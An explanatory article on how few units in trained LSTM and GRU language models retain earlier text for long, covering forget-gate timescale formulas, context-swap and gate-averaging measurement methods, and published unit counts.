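# Long-Timescale Units in LSTM Language Models: How Few There Are, Why, and What They Track

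## What is a long-timescale unit in an LSTM language model?

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of stored numbers forward from each item to the next. Each number belongs to one *unit*, and the LSTM language models that researchers have examined most closely have between 1,300 and about 3,100 units. A long-timescale unit is one whose number still reflects a piece of text well after the network has read it. Such units are a small minority in trained models, and in most units the influence of earlier text fades within a few words.

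A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token can be a word or a single character. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. The text has no labels for grammar or topic, so anything a unit comes to track emerges from next-token prediction alone. The usual score is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 52 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 52 equally likely words. For character models, researchers report bits per character, which measures the same kind of quantity on a logarithmic scale. A score of 1.62 bits corresponds to a choice among about three equally likely characters.

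Older n-gram models used a fixed window, typically the last four words (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020, *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*). An LSTM has no such window, but it must hold everything it will use later in a fixed-size memory. Transformers, which keep direct access to every earlier token, now dominate large language models (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026, *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*). But gated recurrence has returned. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a 125-billion-parameter model in which three of every four layers carry a recurrent state with a learned decay and the fourth uses attention.

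### How one unit stores and releases information

Two equations describe what happens in a single unit at each token:

c_t = f_t c_(t-1) + i_t g_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

The subscript t counts tokens. The *cell state* c_t is the number that the unit carries forward, and c_(t-1) is its value one token earlier. The *forget gate* f_t, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old state that the unit keeps, so a higher value means less forgetting. The candidate g_t, between -1 and 1, is the new content, and the *input gate* i_t, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it that the unit adds to the state. The function tanh maps the state to the range from -1 to 1, and the *output gate* o_t sets how much of the result the unit passes to the rest of the network as its output h_t.

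The network computes the gates afresh at every token. For the forget gate the rule is

f_t = σ(w·x_t + u·h_(t-1) + b)

where x_t is the current input to the layer, h_(t-1) is the list of outputs of all units in the layer one token earlier, w and u are learned weights, b is a learned constant called the *bias*, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other two gates follow the same rule with their own weights. Because h_(t-1) contains every unit's output, one unit can open or shut the gates of another.

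Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, describe how a unit can use these gates to store an item reliably. In an example with invented numbers, the forget gate is near 0 and the input gate near 1 at the token to be remembered, so a candidate value of 0.9 replaces the previous state. Over the next five tokens, the input gate stays closed and the forget gate stays at 0.98, so the state decays to about 0.81. The state doesn't affect the rest of the network while the output gate is closed. When the output gate opens, the unit outputs tanh(0.81), or about 0.67. At the following token, a forget gate near 0 erases the state.

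The original LSTM had no forget gate, according to *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015). Researchers added one later so that the network could reset its own state. Without a forget gate, the factor in front of c_(t-1) is always 1, and the cell adds new content to the old. The cell design therefore permits very long memory, and most units have short memory because of the values their forget gates take after training.

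### Why the forget gate sets the timescale

Suppose a unit holds the state c_0 and nothing new arrives. Mahto and colleagues formalise this by setting the input to zero and ignoring the influence of other units, which leaves a constant forget gate f = σ(b). Each token multiplies the state by f, so after n tokens the state is

c_n = f^n c_0 = e^(-n/T) c_0, with T = -1/ln(f)

T is the unit's timescale, the number of tokens after which the state has shrunk to 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its starting value. Substituting f = 1/(1 + e^(-b)) gives T = 1/ln(1 + e^(-b)). Solving for the bias b gives b = -ln(e^(1/T) - 1), so an engineer can calculate the bias that produces a given timescale.

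| Bias b | Forget gate f | Timescale T (tokens) | Tokens until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| 2.97 | 0.95 | 20 | 13.9 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 99.5 | 69 |

The timescale rises very steeply as the forget gate approaches 1. Raising the gate from 0.50 to 0.90 adds eight tokens to the timescale, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds ninety. A long timescale therefore requires a gate that stays in a narrow range just below 1. Hartl and colleagues make the same point about current models related to the LSTM, in which information from the start of a long context fades unless the forget gates stay close to 1.

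The last column helps when comparing studies, because some researchers report T and others report the number of tokens until an effect has halved. Under pure exponential decay, a unit that loses half its state in 7 tokens has a T of about 10.

The interpretation of gates as time constants owes much to *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018), which examines what a recurrent network needs to handle input that may be stretched in time. If the input runs at a fraction α of its former speed, the network must mix a share α of new content with a share 1 - α of its old state at each step to behave as before, and it then forgets over roughly 1/α steps. If the speed varies, α must become a learned function of the input with a new value at every step, which is a gate. In an LSTM, the forget gate takes the place of 1 - α and the input gate takes the place of α. A unit with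 timescale T therefore has a forget gate near 1 - 1/T and an input gate near 1/T.

Tallec and Ollivier also applied this argument to the common advice to start training with a forget-gate bias of 1 or 2, which gives a timescale of 3.2 or 7.9 tokens, respectively. They thought this worked for medium-length dependencies but not for long ones. They proposed drawing the starting biases from a range that matches the dependencies in the data, but still letting training change them, since a rare event may require an abrupt change of timescale.

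A unit's timescale T summarizes its behavior over a body of text, but the same unit can keep one item for a long time and discard another at once. This is because the forget gate changes with every token, and the fraction of an item that survives is the product of all the gate values since the unit stored it. If the gate stays at 0.99 for twenty tokens and then falls to 0.05 for one, 82 per cent of the item remains after the first twenty tokens and only 4 per cent after the next. The average gate value over the whole stretch gives a T of about 18, which describes neither the slow decay nor the sudden drop.

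The derivation also leaves out the other units. Information can pass from one cell to others through its output and return later, so the network as a whole may retain something for longer than any one unit's T suggests. However, *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites two later analyses, one by Ohno and Kumagai and one by Can and colleagues, that relaxed some of the simplifying assumptions and still found that the forget gate plays a leading role.

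### What counts as long, and what a long timescale leaves open

The formula sets no cut-off between short and long timescales, so every count of long-timescale units depends on a chosen threshold. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) count a unit as long-timescale if its timescale exceeds 7 words in a word-level model or 10 characters in a character-level one. They measure the timescale by swapping the preceding text and tracking how quickly the difference in the unit's activity fades, rather than by using the gate formula.

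A long timescale shows that a unit retains something, but not what it retains or whether the model's predictions depend on it. Researchers test for dependence by *ablation*, which means setting a unit's activity to zero, running the model again and measuring what it now gets wrong. Lakretz and colleagues did this for every unit of one model in turn. A sharp drop in accuracy on one kind of sentence is good evidence that the unit helps the model handle such sentences. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that the unit does not contribute, because other units may carry the same information.

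### Three models that recur in the research

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained word-level models on Wikipedia text in four languages. The English model, which has two layers of 650 units, became the standard one for studying individual units. Lakretz and colleagues and Chien and colleagues both studied the released copy, so readers can compare their findings unit by unit. Units 1 to 650 are in the first layer and units 651 to 1300 are in the second.

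Gulordava and colleagues shuffled the model's training text by sentence, so the sentence before a full stop was normally unrelated to the one after it. Chien and colleagues later found that most units showed almost no dependence on text before a full stop. A model trained on unrelated sentences loses nothing useful by dropping earlier text at that point, so the reset may be due more to the shuffled text than to LSTMs in general.

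*Tabula nearly rasa* (Hahn and Baroni, 2019) studies how much a network can learn about language without being given words. Hahn and Baroni lower-cased Wikipedia text, removed the spaces and trained models to predict one character at a time. Their English LSTM has three layers of 1,024 units. Its timescales are measured in characters, so a timescale of 10 covers only about two English words.

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) introduced the third model in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, aiming for the lowest possible perplexity with an unmodified LSTM cell. It has three layers, which have 1,150, 1,150 and 400 units in the version Mahto and colleagues used. They trained their own copies, and a unit's index in one training run does not identify the same unit in another.

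| Model | Units per layer | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulordava and colleagues, English | 650, 650 | Sample of 90 million Wikipedia tokens, including validation text | Perplexity 52.1 (mean of the five best models) |
| Hahn and Baroni, English | 1,024, 1,024, 1,024 | Wikipedia, about 2.3 billion words, without spaces | 1.62 bits per character |
| Merity and colleagues | 1,150, 1,150, 400 | Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million words) or WikiText-2 (about 2 million) | Perplexity 57.3 or 65.8 |

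Perplexity is not a fair way to rank the models, because the Penn Treebank version has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and no capitals, numbers or punctuation, while Gulordava and colleagues used the 50,000 most frequent words of their corpus.

### The puzzle

LSTM language models handle dependencies that span several words, and sometimes many more. Gulordava and colleagues tested number agreement between words separated by at least three tokens, such as "girl" and "thinks" in "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks". A model passed if it gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. In English, the LSTM succeeded on 81 per cent of sentences, compared with 63 per cent for a five-word n-gram model and 70 per cent for an LSTM restricted to five-token windows. When the researchers replaced the content words at random, so that meaning could not help, the full LSTM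 still scored 74 per cent, while the n-gram model fell to 43 per cent. The English set had only 41 original sentences, but the LSTM also did better than the other models in Italian, Hebrew and Russian, and it came close to human performance in Italian.

Hahn and Baroni found something similar in German, where an article must match its noun in case. Their character-level LSTM stayed well above 80 per cent accuracy when three words separated the article from its noun, a distance of many characters. For longer distances, Chien and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Khandelwal and colleagues in which up to 200 tokens of earlier text affected an LSTM's perplexity, although exact word order mattered only within the last 50.

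Yet when Chien and colleagues mapped individual units in the word-level and character-level models, they found that only a small minority retained information about earlier text for more than a few tokens. This is not very surprising given the agreement results alone, because the agreeing words were separated by an average of only 3.6 to 4.5 words, depending on the language, and a unit with a modest timescale could bridge much of that gap. It is harder to reconcile with an influence from 200 tokens back, since most units retain little after three tokens. Either a few long-timescale units carry much of the information, or it persists by passing among units that each retain it only briefly, or both.

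## How is the timescale of a unit measured?

Researchers have estimated the timescale of an LSTM unit mainly by changing the earlier text and measuring how long the unit's activity stays different, or by using the unit's forget gate to calculate how fast its state decays. The two estimates can differ because a unit can reflect earlier text that it does not store itself. Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because studies of brain recordings define and measure timescales in different ways (Zeraati, Levina and colleagues, 2024, *Neural timescales from a computational perspective*).

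### Swapping the earlier text

The context-swap method comes from brain imaging. In *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex*, Chien and Honey (2020) studied how the brain combines successive parts of a spoken story. Two groups of people heard the same sentence after different preceding material. Chien and Honey used functional magnetic resonance imaging to measure how long each brain region took to respond the same way in both groups. A region that still responds differently well into the shared sentence must retain something from before it, because both groups are hearing the same words. Regions at higher stages of processing took longer to reach a common response.

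Chien and colleagues applied the same idea to LSTMs. Instead of two groups of listeners, one network reads the same words several times after different openings. For the word-level model, the procedure ran as follows:

1. They took long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina* and split each one at ", and". The part before the split had to be longer than 10 words and the part after it longer than 25. The model had learned from Wikipedia, so they kept only sentences that it predicted reasonably well, with a mean perplexity below 200. This left 77 sentences.
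2. They ran the model on each original sentence and recorded every unit's activity.
3. They replaced the first part with 30 random segments from elsewhere in the novel, each longer than 10 words, and ran the model again for each replacement.
4. At every token of the shared second part, they took the absolute difference between a unit's activity after the original opening and its activity after a replacement.
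5. They fitted a curve to each unit's differences and read off the number of tokens until the difference had fallen by half.

The test of the character-level model used the same 77 sentences with 25 replacements each, but followed the difference over 80 characters instead of 25 words. The procedure needs only recorded activity, so it works for any recurrent network, with or without forget gates.

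Chien and colleagues measured single units only in the top layer of each model, which was the second layer of the word-level model (650 units) and the third layer of the character-level model (1,024 units). They chose the top layer after comparing whole layers. For each layer, they correlated the cell states with the original opening and the cell states with a replacement. The correlation was near 0 while the openings differed and rose towards 1 once the shared part began, but it rose more slowly in higher layers. Any percentage from this work therefore describes the layer with the longest memory and would probably be lower for the network as a whole.

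The fitted curve is a logistic function,

Y(x) = L / (1 + e^(-k(x - x_0))) + d

where x is the number of tokens since the shared part began, L is the height of the drop, x_0 is the point where the curve is steepest, k sets the steepness and is negative for a falling curve, and d is the level at which the curve flattens out. This form suits units that behave in different ways. If x_0 lies several tokens into the shared part, the difference holds steady and then drops. If x_0 lies well before the start, the curve looks much like exponential decay. A value of d above zero allows for a difference that never disappears.

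Chien and colleagues excluded 15 of the 650 units. The logistic curve did not fit one unit, and the other 14 either showed no difference before the shared part began or showed a difference that grew afterward. In the character-level model, they excluded 12 of 1,024 units for the same reasons.

It is unclear whether the curves show cell states or outputs. The description of the method refers to cell-state activity, but the results refer to the activity of hidden units, which usually means the output h_t. If the curves show outputs, a unit that keeps information in its cell state while its output gate is closed would appear to have lost it, and its measured timescale would be too short.

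### A problem with the half-maximum formula

Chien and colleagues describe a unit's timescale as its time to half-maximum. The formula they print for the word-level model looks for the point at which the fitted curve reaches the level

(Y(0) - Y(24)) / 2

where Y(0) is the difference at the start of the shared part and Y(24) is the difference 24 tokens later. This is half the size of the drop, which is not the same as the halfway point of the drop. The halfway point is (Y(0) + Y(24)) / 2. If the difference starts at 1.0 and ends at 0.2, the halfway point is 0.6, half the starting value is 0.5, and the printed formula gives 0.4. The three levels coincide only if the difference has vanished by the end.

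How much this matters depends on the unit. The table below shows the result for a unit whose difference decays exponentially with timescale T, and so falls to half its starting value after T ln 2 tokens, or about 0.69 T. The values come from the formulas and are not rounded to whole tokens. Some lie beyond the 25-token window, where a researcher would have to extrapolate the curve.

| Timescale T | Tokens to half the starting value | Tokens to the halfway point of the drop | Tokens to the level in the printed formula |
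|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 21 |
| 50 | 34.7 | 10.6 | 83 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 11.3 | 224 |

The choice of level greatly changes long timescales but hardly affects short ones. With the halfway point, the result cannot exceed 12 tokens under exponential decay, however long the unit's memory, because the calculation uses whatever difference remains at token 24 as the floor. With the printed formula, the curve doesn't reach the required level within the window if more than a third of the difference remains at the end, which happens when T exceeds about 22.

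The printed definition has a second fault. It takes the largest whole number t for which Y(t) is below the required level. On a falling curve, every token after the crossing meets that condition, so the largest such t is the last token considered. Chien and colleagues presumably meant the token at which the curve crosses the level. The printed definition therefore can't literally describe what they computed, and readers can check the released code for the level they used.

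The uncertainty has little effect on how many units count as long-timescale. Chien and colleagues' threshold of 7 words corresponds to a T of about 10 if the level is half the starting value, 13 if it is the halfway point, and 9 if it is the printed one. All three levels rank exponentially decaying units in the same order. The exact timescales of the longest-lived units are much less reliable. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that some units still showed a large difference after more than 20 shared tokens and may have had longer timescales than the method could measure.

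### Averaging the forget gate

Mahto and colleagues estimated timescales from the gates themselves. Because the forget gate changes at every token in a working model, they ran the model on test sequences of 70 tokens, averaged each unit's gate over all tokens and sequences, and put the average into the formula for a constant gate:

T = -1/ln(mean f)

This method is simpler than a context swap because it needs no altered text or fitted curve. It also applies equally well to every layer.

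They tested the estimate on a model whose gate biases they had fixed to give each unit a chosen timescale. After training, the estimated timescales of the 1,150 units in the second layer correlated strongly with the chosen ones. The bias therefore largely determines a unit's average gate, even though training can still change how the gate responds to words and to other units. The correlation is weaker evidence about memory, because both timescales describe the gate rather than how long the unit retains information from the text.

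*Open reviews* (2023) describes how Vo, Jain and colleagues used a language model with a fixed distribution of timescales to map processing timescales across the human cortex. Using a model's timescales as a reference in this way works only if each unit's gate timescale is a fair guide to what the unit retains.

Estimates of long timescales are also very sensitive to small errors in the average gate value. An average of 0.997 gives a T of about 333 tokens, and 0.998 gives about 500. Both are much longer than the 70-token test sequences, so they are extrapolations from the gate, not observations of memory over hundreds of tokens.

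The estimated timescale also depends on how the gate values are averaged. The share of an old state that survives a stretch of text is the product of the gate values, so the average that matches survival is the geometric mean, which comes from averaging ln(f). Mahto and colleagues used the arithmetic mean, which is never smaller. In the earlier example, where a gate stays at 0.99 for twenty tokens and then falls to 0.05, the geometric mean gives a T of 6.6 instead of 18. The published estimates therefore tend towards longer timescales, especially for units that sometimes erase their state abruptly.

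### Counting how often a gate is nearly open or nearly closed

In an earlier paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained character-level LSTMs on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel source code. They calculated the share of time each gate spent right-saturated (above 0.9) and left-saturated (below 0.1) while the network processed test text, rather than averaging the gate's values.

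Karpathy and colleagues found several forget gates that were right-saturated almost all the time. They described these units as nearly perfect integrators, which keep almost all of their previous state and add new content to it. They found no forget gate that was consistently left-saturated, so no unit discarded its previous state at every step.

However, the 0.9 threshold is too low to identify long memory. A gate that stays just above 0.9 gives a T of only about 10 characters, or roughly two English words, while one that stays at 0.999 gives a T of about 1,000. Both count as right-saturated all the time. Some of the units Karpathy and colleagues found may well have had gates very close to 1, but the saturation share alone can't establish that.

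### Two units with the same average gate

The strength of the saturation method is that it distinguishes between units with the same average forget gate value. For example, a hypothetical unit A could have a forget gate that is 1 for eight tokens and 0 for the ninth, in a repeating cycle, while the forget gate of unit B is always 0.89, the same as unit A's average.

| Measure | Unit A: holds, then erases | Unit B: decays steadily |
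|---|---|---|
| Mean forget gate | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gate timescale T | 8.5 tokens | 8.5 tokens |
| State left after eight tokens, starting with a new cycle | 100% | 39% |
| State left after nine tokens | 0% | 35% |
| Share of time with the gate above 0.9 | 89% | 0% |
| Share of time with the gate below 0.1 | 11% | 0% |
| Average time for a context difference to halve | 4.5 tokens | 5.9 tokens |

Two units can have the same gate timescale but very different saturation shares. For example, one might carry a single fact intact across a short clause and then clear it for the next one, while the other keeps only a fading trace of recent words.

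A context swap doesn't separate them well either, as the last row shows. In that row, the split between the openings and the shared text is assumed to be equally likely to fall anywhere in unit A's cycle, so the difference lasts eight tokens in some sentences and disappears at once in others. The average difference falls in a straight line and reaches half its initial value after 4.5 tokens, close to unit B's 5.9. A researcher would have to look at the shape of the curve or at individual sentences to see that the units work differently.

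Saturation shares also lose information, because they ignore the order of the gate values. A gate that is 1 for eighty tokens and then 0 for ten has the same shares as unit A's gate, but it can hold an item ten times as long.

### Why the two approaches can disagree about one unit

The cell-state equation shows when a context swap and a gate reading should give the same answer. Let c_t be a unit's state after the original opening and c'_t its state after a replacement, with D_t as the difference between them. Marking the gates and candidate in the second run in the same way, and subtracting one equation from the other, gives

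D_t = f_t D_(t-1) + (f_t - f'_t) c'_(t-1) + (i_t g_t - i'_t g'_t)

The first term is what remains of the old difference after one step of forgetting. The other two terms arise if the different openings still affect the unit's gates or the new content it receives. If they don't, both terms are zero, and the difference after n tokens is the starting difference multiplied by the forget-gate values at each of those n steps. The decay measured in the swap then depends only on the forget gate, and if the gate is also constant, the half-time is exactly T ln 2.

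In a real network, the last two terms are rarely zero. The gates and the candidate depend on the outputs of every unit in the layer, and some of those outputs are still affected by the opening. In the second layer, even the input differs between the runs, although the words are the same, because it consists of the first layer's outputs.

Suppose a unit's forget gate is always 0, and at each token the unit copies the content of a neighbor that retains information for a long time. The copying unit's gate timescale is zero because it stores nothing from one token to the next. Its context-swap timescale is about as long as the neighbor's because its state still reflects the earlier text. A count of long-timescale units based on context swaps can therefore include units that only relay information, while a count based on gate averages includes only units that store it.

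The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. A gate average covers all positions in the test text, whereas a context swap begins at one kind of position. A unit that keeps its state for long stretches but clears it after a comma and "and" would have a high average gate but a short timescale in Chien and colleagues' main test.

### How the choice of text affects a context swap

Chien and colleagues tested whether their timescales depended on the novel or on the split at ", and". When they changed either one, the new timescales correlated with the original ones at above 0.8. This suggests that the general ranking is stable, although individual units can still move a good deal within it.

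A harder problem is that a swap reveals only information that differs between the openings. For example, if a unit tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks and neither opening leaves a quotation open, the unit's state may be the same in both runs, however long it could hold the information. A unit that tracks something rare may therefore show almost no difference on average, and Chien and colleagues excluded units with no difference at the start. Common features can also match, so two openings with singular subjects may leave a unit that stores grammatical number in the same state. Chien and colleagues obtained timescales of only about 3 words for two units already known to support number agreement over longer distances.

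A small but lasting effect may also not show up in the half-time. Suppose that 80 per cent of a unit's average difference decays with a T of 1 token and the other 20 per cent with a T of 50. The total falls to half in just under one token, so the unit would count as short-lived, but 13 per cent of the difference remains after 20 tokens. If many units behaved this way, a network could retain considerable information about distant text with very few units above the 7-word threshold.

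### Has anyone compared the methods on one model?

Mahto and colleagues came closest. Besides reading the gates, they replaced single words with the unknown-word marker and measured how much this changed a layer's cell states some number of tokens later. They divided the size of the change by the size of the original state and averaged the result over the test sequences.

They then applied this test to the model with fixed gate biases. They sorted its second-layer units by their chosen timescales, divided them into groups of 100, and found that the effect of a missing word faded faster in groups with shorter timescales. This held for models trained on Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2. This result is better evidence than the correlation between chosen and estimated timescales, because it links the gate to what the cell state retains.

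The test leaves several questions about ordinary LSTMs unanswered. Averages over 100 units can hide large disagreements about individual units, and fixed biases may make the gates steadier than they would otherwise be. Removing one word is also a much smaller change than replacing a whole opening.

No published study appears to have calculated both a context-swap timescale and a gate timescale for each unit of an ordinarily trained LSTM. A researcher could easily do this with the model that Gulordava and colleagues released, by recording the forget gates during the same runs that produce the context-swap curves. Existing results come from different models, texts and layers, so when the two methods give different shares of long-timescale units, the choice of method is only one possible reason.

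## How few units have long timescales in the LSTM and GRU models measured?

Fewer than 15 per cent of units have long timescales in each of the three LSTM language models for which researchers have published the share. Chien and colleagues measured two of them, the word-level model of Gulordava and colleagues and the character-level model of Hahn and Baroni, by replacing the earlier text. Mahto and colleagues measured the third, which uses the design of Merity and colleagues and was trained on Penn Treebank, by averaging its forget gate values.

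The table also includes models with no published share of long-timescale units. Chien and colleagues trained a smaller word-level LSTM and a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) model themselves. A GRU is simpler than an LSTM unit. It carries one number instead of a separate cell state and output, and its *update gate* sets how much of that number new content replaces. Karpathy and colleagues examined the forget gates of character-level LSTMs in 2015 but gave no percentages.

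| Model | Layer | Method | Threshold | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM (635 units measured) | 2 of 2 | Context swap | 7 words | About 13% above; about 70% are under 3 words |
| Character-level LSTM (1,012 units measured) | 3 of 3 | Context swap | 10 characters | Fewer than 15% above; over 63% are under 3 characters |
| LSTM of the Merity design, Penn Treebank | Not stated | Average forget gate | T of 10 words | Over 90% below |
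| Word-level GRU (650 units per layer) | 2 of 2 | Context swap | None stated | Small minority, no figure |
| Word-level LSTM (100 units per layer) | 2 of 2 | Context swap | None stated | Small minority, no figure |
| Character-level LSTM of Karpathy and colleagues | All 3 | Gate saturation | Forget gate above 0.9 almost always | Several units, no figure |

In the word-level model, these shares amount to about 83 units with timescales above 7 words and 445 with timescales below 3 words, with a little over 100 in between. In the character-level model, the unit with the longest timescale took about 50 characters to lose half its difference. Gate timescales in the Penn Treebank model ranged from 0 to 150 words.

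### How the threshold changes the count

Lowering the threshold from 7 words to 3 raises the share of units counted as long-timescale in the word-level model from about 13 per cent to about 30 per cent. Timescales fall steeply within that range, judging by three units that Lakretz and colleagues had already identified. Unit 1150, whose activity follows the structure of the sentence, had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th of 635. Units 776 and 988, which store grammatical number, ranked 129th with timescales of about 3 words, so a threshold of 7 words excludes them.

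Unit 1150's rank of 64th doesn't quite fit the 13 per cent figure. If 83 units had timescales above 7 words, unit 1150 should be among them. Chien and colleagues rounded timescales up to whole words, so several units may have tied at 7, and the 13 per cent may include them. In that case, at most 63 units, or about 10 per cent, were strictly above 7 words.

The Penn Treebank result is similar. Its threshold of 10 words is equivalent to a half-time of about 7, and fewer than 10 per cent of units exceeded it. This agreement is only rough support, because the models and training texts differ and the gate formula is less reliable in a working network. Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, argue that a forget gate can still be read as a timescale while input continues if the effect of a unit's past state on the model's error shrinks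 exponentially with time. In their experiments, existing networks met this condition early in training on several tasks, but Mahto and colleagues measured a fully trained model.

### Why word and character counts are not comparable

The shares of 13 and 15 per cent are based on timescales in different units, one in words and the other in characters. The copy of *Anna Karenina* that Chien and colleagues used has 427,804 words and 1,965,719 characters, or about 4.6 characters per word. So 3 characters are less than one word, 10 characters are about two words, and the longest timescale, 50 characters, is about eleven words.

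A threshold of seven words would be about 32 characters. The share of character-level units with timescales above that must be lower than 15 per cent, but Chien and colleagues don't report the figure. At a threshold of two words, at least 30 per cent of the word-level units would count as long-lived.

The comparison would still be unfair if both distances were converted to the same unit. A character-level model has to keep track of the letters in the current word to predict the next one, and this model had the added difficulty of text without spaces. A word-level model receives each word as a single token. Some of the short-timescale units in the character-level model probably serve functions that the word-level model doesn't need.

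### The GRU and the smaller LSTM

Chien and colleagues trained their two extra models on the same Wikipedia text to see whether the pattern held for another architecture and another size. The GRU reached a validation perplexity of 118.36 after 30 passes through the training text, and the LSTM with 100 units per layer reached 98.75 after 56 passes. Both predict text much worse than Gulordava and colleagues' model, which has a perplexity of 52.1 and used the best of 68 combinations of settings.

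Long-timescale units were a small minority in both the LSTM and GRU models. The GRU had a larger proportion of short-lived units than the 650-unit LSTM, but Chien and colleagues warn that the GRU's settings were not optimal. Its shortage of long timescales may therefore reflect poor training rather than the GRU design, especially since an earlier, half-trained version had even fewer long-timescale units.

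Chien and colleagues also caution that the timescales of the two LSTMs are difficult to compare quantitatively. Even so, the smaller model rules out the idea that a language model needs a fixed number of long-timescale units, such as the 83 in the larger LSTM. That many would take up most of the smaller model's 100-unit layer, but the researchers found only a small subset, so the number of long-timescale units must have fallen with the size of the layer.

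Karpathy and colleagues found forget gates that were nearly always open, but this is weaker evidence that long-lived units are scarce. They presented the gates in a scatter plot without a count, and the plot doesn't show whether these units made up 2 per cent of the layer or 20 per cent.

### What happens when the test text changes

Chien and colleagues repeated their word-level measurement with 500 long sentences from Wikipedia. The new timescales correlated with those from *Anna Karenina* at r = 0.82. They then split the Wikipedia sentences after the fifteenth token instead of at ", and". The timescales from the two split points correlated at r = 0.83.

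A stable ranking doesn't confirm the share of 13 per cent, because the correlations would be just as high if every timescale doubled.

Chien and colleagues also tested splits at a full stop, by replacing the first sentence in each of 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from the novel. Most units then had timescales near zero, so they kept almost nothing from the previous sentence. This is probably because the model was trained on shuffled sentences. The 13 per cent figure therefore applies only within a sentence, and far fewer units in this model retain information across a sentence boundary.

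In another test, Chien and colleagues shuffled the words of the original opening instead of replacing it with different text. Most units had about the same timescale in both tests. The exceptions were almost all long-timescale units, which had shorter timescales in the shuffled test. The researchers conclude that these units can hold context for a long time only if it is a coherent sequence of words.

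Another possible explanation is that a unit records which words have occurred but not their order. A shuffled opening contains the same words as the original, so such a unit would be in nearly the same state after both, and the small difference could soon disappear. Replacing the words would produce a larger and more lasting difference. The shuffling test alone therefore doesn't distinguish a unit that depends on coherent sentences from one that stores something like a topic.

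### Differences between layers

Higher layers also had longer memory in Chien and colleagues' GRU and smaller LSTM. Karpathy and colleagues found a related difference in their character-level models. Gates in the second and third layers were often close to 0 or 1, while first-layer gates mostly had intermediate values. In their GRU, the first layer hardly used its previous state. The difference between layers appeared in all their models, but they could not explain it.

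Higher layers don't always have longer memories. In Mahto and colleagues' ordinary LSTM trained on Penn Treebank, the effect of a missing word lasted longer in the first layer than in the second, but when the same design was trained on WikiText-2, it lasted longer in the second. The training text may affect which layer retains information longer.

The results also depend on what counts as memory. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) tested whether the exact characters a network has read can be identified from a layer's state. They trained a separate decoder network for each layer and each distance to name the character that many steps back. In character-level LSTM and GRU models with four layers of 320 units, decoder accuracy fell from the first layer to the fourth.

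This could mean that higher layers discard the characters or store them in a form that is harder to decode. Koppula and colleagues doubled the depth of the decoders for the third and fourth layers, and accuracy improved by less than 5 per cent. Discarding is therefore the more likely explanation, though an even stronger decoder might recover more.

The result is compatible with the longer timescales that Chien and colleagues measured in higher layers. A higher layer can lose the spelling of a word and keep a trace of its grammar or meaning. A context swap would detect that trace because it picks up any lasting difference, but a decoder that has to recover a particular letter would fail.

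### How a network with few long-lived units can use 200 words

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how far back text can be and still affect a whole network's predictions. They used LSTMs of the Merity design, in which Mahto and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of gate timescales were below 10 words. At test time, Khandelwal's team gave each model only the most recent words and compared its perplexity with its perplexity when given all the earlier text.

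The models needed about 150 words of context on Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2 to come within about 1 per cent of their full-context perplexity. Khandelwal and colleagues put the effective context at about 200 words. This length stayed much the same when they changed the network size, the dropout rate (the share of activity randomly switched off during training) or how many words back error signals travelled during training.

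Sentences in these texts average 21 to 24 words, so the models were using information from at least seven sentences back. They can't have been clearing everything at the end of each sentence, as most units do in the model of Gulordava and colleagues. Not all LSTM language models, therefore, reset almost completely at a full stop.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what information the models used at each distance. Shuffling the most recent 20 words made predictions much worse, but shuffling 20 words further back had much less effect. Shuffling all the words more than 50 words back made no difference. Replacing those words with others did make predictions worse, so the models still used which words had occurred there, but not their order.

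The amount of context that mattered also depended on the word being predicted. For determiners such as "the", only the last 10 words mattered. Predicting words that appeared at least 800 times in the training text took no more than about 50 words of context, while predicting rarer words took more than 200.

Part of the apparent conflict with the unit counts comes from the different measures. A context-swap timescale is the distance at which an effect has fallen by half, while the 200-word figure is the distance beyond which almost no benefit remains. Under exponential decay, an effect takes 6.6 times as long to fall to 1 per cent as to fall to half, so a unit with a half-time of 7 words would still have about 1 per cent of its original state after 47 words.

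A unit with a gate timescale of 10 words retains only about two billionths of its state after 200 words, too little to carry information that far. A unit with a timescale of 150 words, at the top of the range that Mahto and colleagues found, would still retain 26 per cent. A few such units could carry distant information without the rest.

Long-timescale units could be few because the network uses little of the distant text. A rough record of which content words have occurred takes less memory than an ordered list of them, and it improves perplexity only slightly. Even a small share can be a fairly large number of units. The model has 2,700 units in its three layers, so 1 per cent would be 27 units, each storing a separate number.

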